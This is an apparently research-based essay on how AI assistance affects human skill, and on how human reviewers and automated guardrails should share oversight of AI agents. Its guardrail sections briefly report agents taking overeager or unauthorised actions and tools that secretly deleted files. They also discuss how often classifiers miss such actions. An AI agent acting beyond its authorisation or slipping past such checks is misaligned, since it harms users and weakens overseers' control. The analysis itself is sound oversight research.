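The Polish study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded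 factors, such as how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors may have hurried if they were busier. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been partly luck.

Even if AI was responsible, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, about four-fifths as many unaided examinations as before. People with decades of experience would probably not lose a skill in three months with that much practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a loss of effort rather than skill, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

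### A Japanese study that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over time. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived kept a high rate without it, and the others showed no significant change.

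This study is also observational, but it is larger and much longer. Both results could be right if doctors become less careful for a few months after they start using AI and then recover. In both studies, though, the doctors still did many examinations without AI, so neither can show what happens to a doctor who has it every day.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, February 2026) points out that in the Japanese data, doctors also found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without AI than with it. Henry and East suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be an immediate effect of using AI rather than an erosion of skill, but it would also make the adenoma detection rate a poor measure of skill, because a doctor can keep the rate high by finding tiny growths while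 missing more serious ones.

In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers noted that few cancers were found, 31 without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would seldom need software to see them, and the researchers thought it more likely that the patients had differed in some unmeasured way. The percentages in the exchange, 1.8% and 0.7%, seem to be shares of all growths found rather than of patients, because 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The share of growths that are cancers falls when AI helps doctors find more small growths, even if they miss no cancers. Per patient, the gap in cancers is smaller but still hard to attribute to chance, while the gap in high-grade adenomas (79 against 72) nearly disappears. The researchers also accept that studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, patients and methods to allow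 a firm conclusion.

### Learning a skill with AI at hand

Randomised experiments provide evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

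In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill closest to checking an AI's code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

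From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
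| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the AI about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took no longer. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more motivated or more able. Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach caused the scores. It expects the harm to be greater with agents such as Claude Code, which leave people less to do than the chat assistant in the experiment.

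AI improved learning in another experiment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test straight afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of that lead. A week later, when nobody cheated, the lead was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

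Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. They scored 0.34 standard deviations above the control group on the day and 0.24 above it a week later, so they kept most of their lead, though the later figure is again imprecise. A few students, probably fewer than ten, had the AI write for them. Graders rated their essays far above the control group's on the day, but a week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's.

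The two experiments rewarded different behaviour. Shen and Tamkin paid the programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. The students had a fixed amount of time and could win prizes for correct test answers, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading. The two groups were also learning different skills. A clear explanation can teach someone how gene editing works, but learning to find faults in code may require making and fixing mistakes. The programmers' result is therefore better evidence about whether people will be able to check an AI's work, though neither experiment tested that directly.

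Experiments that randomised how learners used AI give stronger evidence that the manner of use matters. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking, for instance with a version of the AI that gave hints and withheld answers. Later test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

None of the experiments covered here followed learners for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a gap between controlled trials, which can measure what people learn but only on a small scale, and companies' records of AI use, which cover vast numbers of people but don't show what any of them learned. We therefore don't know whether AI is eroding skills across a profession.

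### Trying less hard when the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what people do just after losing access to AI. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants, some worked on problems with an AI assistant that could immediately give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

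| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: had AI before / never had it | Skipped: had AI before / never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance.

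In each experiment, extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in solved problems. The rest is wrong answers, which could come from carelessness or from less practice on the earlier problems. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so loss of an old skill is an unlikely explanation.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same share as people who had never had AI. Both groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

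A doctor has far stronger reasons to persist than someone doing fractions online for a fixed fee. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so the effect might wear off within an hour. Still, the finding fits the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues offered for the Polish endoscopists. If that explanation is right, a department whose AI breaks down should worry about the first few examinations without it as well as about skills lost over the years.

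### Practising without AI

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. Airlines have long faced this problem because automated systems do much of the flying.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot how to steer) both switched off. Yet the pilots' ability to fly by hand was mostly intact. On the simulated arrivals without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses.

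The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work. They made more frequent and more serious mistakes when they had to track the aircraft's position without a map display, decide the next navigational step, or recognise a failed instrument after the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

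Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, so the weak results don't prove that the pilots lost skill. But the results fit a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their ability to remember procedures and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

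Checking an AI's work is much more like noticing that an instrument has failed than like steering, so a clinic that has its doctors write a few notes without AI each week may be maintaining the wrong skill. It might do better to have them look for known errors in old notes. Radiologists could likewise practise on archived scans with known outcomes, so current patients would still get the benefit of a useful AI.

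Employers would also have to make sure that people don't use AI during unaided practice. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Employers can give reviewers practice during ordinary work by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system that is made to fail more often to keep them alert. The earlier reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, should usually defer to a more accurate AI. If an employer plants so many errors that only 80% of the AI's answers are right, the reviewer and the AI will be right equally often when they disagree. A reviewer who learns from this to back their own judgement in half of all disagreements will overturn many good answers in real work.

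An employer could reduce the risk by putting most planted errors in separate practice sets and telling reviewers how often the real system makes mistakes. A few secret errors in daily work would still be useful, as long as someone removes any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient's record. Comparing reviewers' results in practice and in daily work would help show whether they have lost skill or are making less effort. A doctor who finds invented examinations in a practice set but misses them on a busy afternoon has the skill and isn't using it, while one who misses them in both needs more training.

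Practice of this kind is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. The spacecraft experiments showed that people check more carefully after experiencing a failure, but they measured this effect only over hours. Nobody has yet shown that regular practice keeps people who work with AI from catching a smaller share of errors over several years.

### Do guardrails escape the problem?

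A guardrail doesn't get worse from lack of practice, and if nobody changes it, it will apply the same check in five years. But the AI it checks and the work people give that AI will have changed by then, so somebody has to notice if the guardrail no longer catches what matters. Bainbridge raised the same problem with automatic alarms. Plants need them because people can't watch for rare faults for long, but someone still has to notice when the alarm itself has failed.

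Developers also learn much of what they need to know about a guardrail from its users. Anthropic's test of auto mode on real overeager actions, for instance, depended on people having noticed those actions. If users stop reading the commands, they will report fewer such cases, and developers will know less about what their guardrail misses. Another AI can search the records for suspicious actions, but a person has to judge at least a sample of what it finds, because the two systems may share a blind spot.

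Guardrails reduce the number of people who need the skill to check AI. Without a guardrail, every user has to be able to recognise a dangerous command. A small team can instead choose the guardrail's thresholds, investigate what it misses and repair it, and they stay in practice because this is their daily work. It is much easier to train and test twenty specialists than a million users. But one misjudgement by the team can affect every user at once.

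Auto mode goes back to asking users for approval after repeated blocks. A user who has reviewed nothing for weeks then has to decide on the actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous. Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and that the systems that least often need a person to intervene may require the greatest investment in training.

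## Who decides when the person, the AI and the guardrail disagree

When auto mode hands control back after repeated blocks, the user changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the classifier. If the user agrees that an action is dangerous, it stays blocked, as it would have without the user. Any second checker also changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the first, so a team's reliability depends heavily on who decides when its members disagree.

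### Five rules applied to 10,000 actions

In an invented example, an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A guardrail flags 59 actions, 9 dangerous and 50 safe. A careful reviewer recognises 80% of dangerous actions, whether or not the guardrail has flagged them, but would also wrongly block 100 safe actions, including 5 of the 50 that the guardrail flagged.

| Rule | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions blocked | Reviews by people |
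|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail decides | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| The person decides | 8 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Either may block | 9.8 | 145 | 9,941 |
| Both must agree to block | 7.2 | 5 | 59 |
| A second person reviews any alarm the first would release | 8.6 | 9.5 | about 106 |

The agent itself has already proposed every action, so letting it decide would stop nothing.

If a person may overrule the guardrail's alarms, an action is blocked only when both agree to block it. The person reviews the 59 flagged actions instead of all 10,000 and releases 45 of the 50 safe ones. But they also release a fifth of the dangerous ones, so the expected number of dangerous actions blocked falls from 9 to 7.2. Letting the person overrule alarms is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less than 25 times as much harm as a blocked safe one (45 ÷ 1.8). That might be true of an agent tidying up a test folder,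 but not of one with access to a production database.

Letting either the person or the guardrail block an action catches the most dangerous actions. But compared with the guardrail alone, it stops only 0.8 more dangerous actions, blocks 95 more safe ones and requires the person to do nearly 10,000 reviews. Nobody is likely to stay careful through that many. If the person caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only 0.14 more than the guardrail alone.

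In the last row, the second person sees only the 47 or so alarms that the first wants to release, and catches 1.4 dangerous actions but wrongly blocks 4.5 safe ones. These figures assume the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The next reviewer will probably miss a danger that one careful person has already missed more than 20% of the time, so the real gain would be smaller.

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a simulation of three automated checkers reviewing software tasks. With each checker's accuracy set at 50%, requiring all three to approve a task let through 1.6% of the bad tasks but rejected 87.6% of the good ones. Requiring only one approval let through 10.5% of the bad tasks and rejected 52.5% of the good ones.

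The most accurate rule depends partly on how common the danger is. Campagner and colleagues show that when a condition is rare, acting only if both the person and the AI warn of it can be more accurate than following the person alone, because it removes false alarms. When the condition is common, acting on a warning from either one can be more accurate than following the AI alone. In the invented example, requiring agreement leaves about 8 wrong decisions out of 10,000, compared with 51 for the guardrail alone, but it lets through nearly three times as many dangerous actions.

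A team can instead make the worse mistake harder to commit. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid in which the software can queue cases for human review but can't reject anyone by itself, because a wrong rejection can deprive someone of aid. For a coding agent, wrongly releasing an action may be the worse mistake, so the team might let the guardrail block actions by itself but require two people to agree before releasing anything irreversible.

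### When the more confident one decides

Another option is to follow whoever is more confident. Many of the 260 ways of choosing between answers that Shi and colleagues tested relied on confidence, and on average they brought no improvement. Part of the difficulty remains even when the people and AI systems give calibrated probabilities, meaning that what they call 90% likely happens 90% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning such probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate person or AI system, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

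A calibrated doctor who feels 90% sure is still wrong in a tenth of such cases. Those could be exactly the cases in which a less confident AI disagrees, and the AI's confident mistakes could likewise occur when a less confident doctor disagrees. Following the more confident one would then give the wrong answer in every disagreement. The theorem shows only that calibrated probabilities can't rule this out, not that it usually happens. The team needs to know something more, such as that one member can spot the other's obvious mistakes.

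In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied real confidence scores in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the questions that tested collaboration, the players on a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. When players and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right. Players based only about 2% of their decisions on the scores and got 52% of those right, compared with 92% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

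Even so, the teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the players' first answers and 59.2% for those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. A player or AI teammate had started with the right answer on only 80.5% of questions, so no rule for picking between existing answers could have matched the teams. The players could discuss the clues and sometimes found an answer nobody had proposed. This is clear synergy, but the question writers had targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI, which left more room for it than most jobs do.

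The tournament also suggests that using a third opinion to break a tie is risky. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt an available right answer about 60% of the time. A third reviewer may be more useful if they examine the evidence before learning who voted for what.

### Why people give AI too little weight

If the person decides, the result depends on how well they weigh the AI's output against their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists. Yet on average the radiologists did no better when they saw its estimates, though they did improve when they saw the patient's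 clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's. They did better when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and wrongly treated its estimate as separate evidence, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray. A radiologist who is rightly sure of a diagnosis might therefore become less sure on seeing that the AI is uncertain.

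Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a similar experiment with members of the public, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. These participants also gave the AI too little weight, but for a different reason. The table shows the estimated weight each group gave to the two sources. A weight of 1 would be right if the sources were independent.

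| | Weight on the AI | Weight on their own information |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The radiologists assessed their own judgement roughly correctly but gave the AI too little weight. The fact-checkers came much closer to giving the AI the right weight but greatly overrated their own judgement. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, quotes Moehring's explanation that radiologists make such judgements constantly and learn over time how far to trust them.

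The two groups would therefore need different training. The researchers estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Telling fact-checkers again how good the AI is would help little, so they would need to learn how often they are wrong when they feel certain instead.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which people followed an AI into error, because someone who can't tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones can easily reject some good answers and accept some bad ones.

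### Teachers who left harsh marks standing

The direction of a machine's error can also affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming from a colleague or from an AI.

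| Average distance from the fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). For the lenient mark, thinking an AI had given it made no significant difference.

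The paper attributes the result mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after marking the work, so the ratings may partly be justifications for their marking. The evidence that the label has an effect is much stronger than the evidence for why it occurs.

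A guardrail's block resembles a harsh mark. If reviewers treat blocks as the teachers treated harsh marks, they will let through fewer wrongly blocked actions than the hypothetical reviewer did. But Yan's participants allowed nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had flagged, so people don't always defer to a machine's objection. The teachers could see whose judgement they were changing, and the prompts in Yan's experiment gave no reason for the flag.

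### An AI that sets out the disagreement

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help doctors settle disagreements with an AI. The doctor and a version of GPT-4 each analysed a written case, and the AI then produced a table of the diagnoses each had proposed, with the evidence for and against them. The trial randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

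| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Neither team's score differed significantly from the AI's, which is 90% in the abstract, close to its median of 89.5%. The trial therefore found augmentation but no synergy. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, so a small difference in either direction is possible.

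On the same cases, doctors in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues had gained only 2 points from an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design. However, only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first could skip the comparison table, and they scored at least as well as those who were supposed to see it every time. The table may therefore have contributed little.

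After doctors consulted the AI as a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were a single point, but some could matter to a patient.

The doctor also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, despite instructions to ignore them, and 3% of the time when it had not received them. An AI that copies the doctor will seldom disagree, and its agreement is very weak evidence that the doctor is right. A clinic that wants a second opinion should have the AI give its answer before it receives the doctor's.

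### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their fact-checking data to work out when a person should decide. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true. Treating the statement as true will be right 80% of the time, so asking a person helps only if people who see that figure are right more often. In the first stage of the experiment, with 1,501 participants, people did better than the AI only when its probability was between about 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time.

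The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person, without AI | 68.9% |
| The person, who sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person without its case-by-case probabilities | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person, who sees its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than using the AI alone or giving people the final say on every case. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Even the best statistical combination of the person's estimate and the AI's reached only 75.3%, so a better rule for settling disagreements would have helped little.

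The benefit of dividing cases between people and the AI nearly disappears with a better AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its probabilities as they had in 2024. The AI alone would reach 86.4% accuracy. The best division, with people deciding 13.9% of cases, would raise that to 86.7%, while giving people the final say on every case would lower it to 83.0%. The AI's true accuracy is probably higher, because wrong or ambiguous labels explained 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

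For the radiologists, too, it was usually best to leave a case to either the radiologist or the AI. RSNA (2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, and the physician Eric Topol argued for separate roles in a journal editorial. In one version, described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Separating roles avoids asking people to weigh advice they tend to weigh badly, but it gives up the discussion that helped the quiz teams.

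### Guardrails for routine cases, trained people for escalations

Supporters of combining the two safeguards would have guardrails check everything and send doubtful cases to trained people. In the invented example, at five minutes per action, a person would need more than 800 hours to review all 10,000 actions but less than five to review the 59 alarms. About one alarm in seven is real, compared with one action in a thousand, so the reviewer has much more reason to pay attention. Checking is also the reviewer's main task, as it was for the professional content moderators who caught 97% of risky videos.

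A company can also lower the guardrail's threshold for raising an alarm if a person will clear the false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold catches all 10 dangerous actions but raises 400 false alarms. The same reviewer would then stop 8 dangerous actions instead of 7.2, but would also wrongly block about 40 safe ones and have 351 more alarms to review. The company can't keep lowering the threshold, because only one alarm in 41 would now be real, and the reviewer might start dismissing alarms without checking them.

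In this arrangement, reviewers need training on why the guardrail raises false alarms, what information it lacks, and when to investigate further before releasing an action. An employer can test them on old alarms whose outcomes are known.

The weakness of reviewing only alarms is that reviewers never see the cases nobody flags. The guardrail in the example misses one dangerous action, which even a perfect reviewer could not stop. On the vague requests that Ji and colleagues tested, auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised actions. If a guardrail with that miss rate had sent its alarms to perfect reviewers, they could have stopped only the remaining 19%.

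Sending human reviewers only the cases the AI is unsure about has the same problem, because an AI can be confidently wrong. In the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers would be right on roughly 62–69% of the statements they received, which implies that at least 60% of the remaining errors would be on statements the AI decided alone. Neither overall accuracy nor the reviewers' accuracy on their own cases would show this.

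Random checks of unflagged actions are a poor way to prevent rare accidents. If the reviewer in the example also checked 200 of the 9,941 actions that the guardrail allowed, they would have at most about a 2% chance of catching the missed danger. Random checks are better for learning what kinds of mistakes a guardrail makes, but when mistakes are this rare, even that takes a very large sample.

Choosing which actions to review by their possible consequences works much better. Suppose 200 of the unflagged actions are irreversible, and there is a 60% chance that the missed danger is one of them. Reviewing those 200 gives a 48% chance of catching it, for the same amount of work. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) supports the general idea in a different setting, where people could check only some of the scores an AI had given. Selecting scores only by how likely the person and the AI were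 to disagree did consistently worse than a method that also considered how much each score helped predict the outcome.

Choosing which actions to review by their possible consequences still depends on recognising a high-stakes action before it runs. This approach would cover a command that openly deletes a database, but not the harmless-looking commands used to test Caper, which ran tools that secretly deleted or overwrote files.
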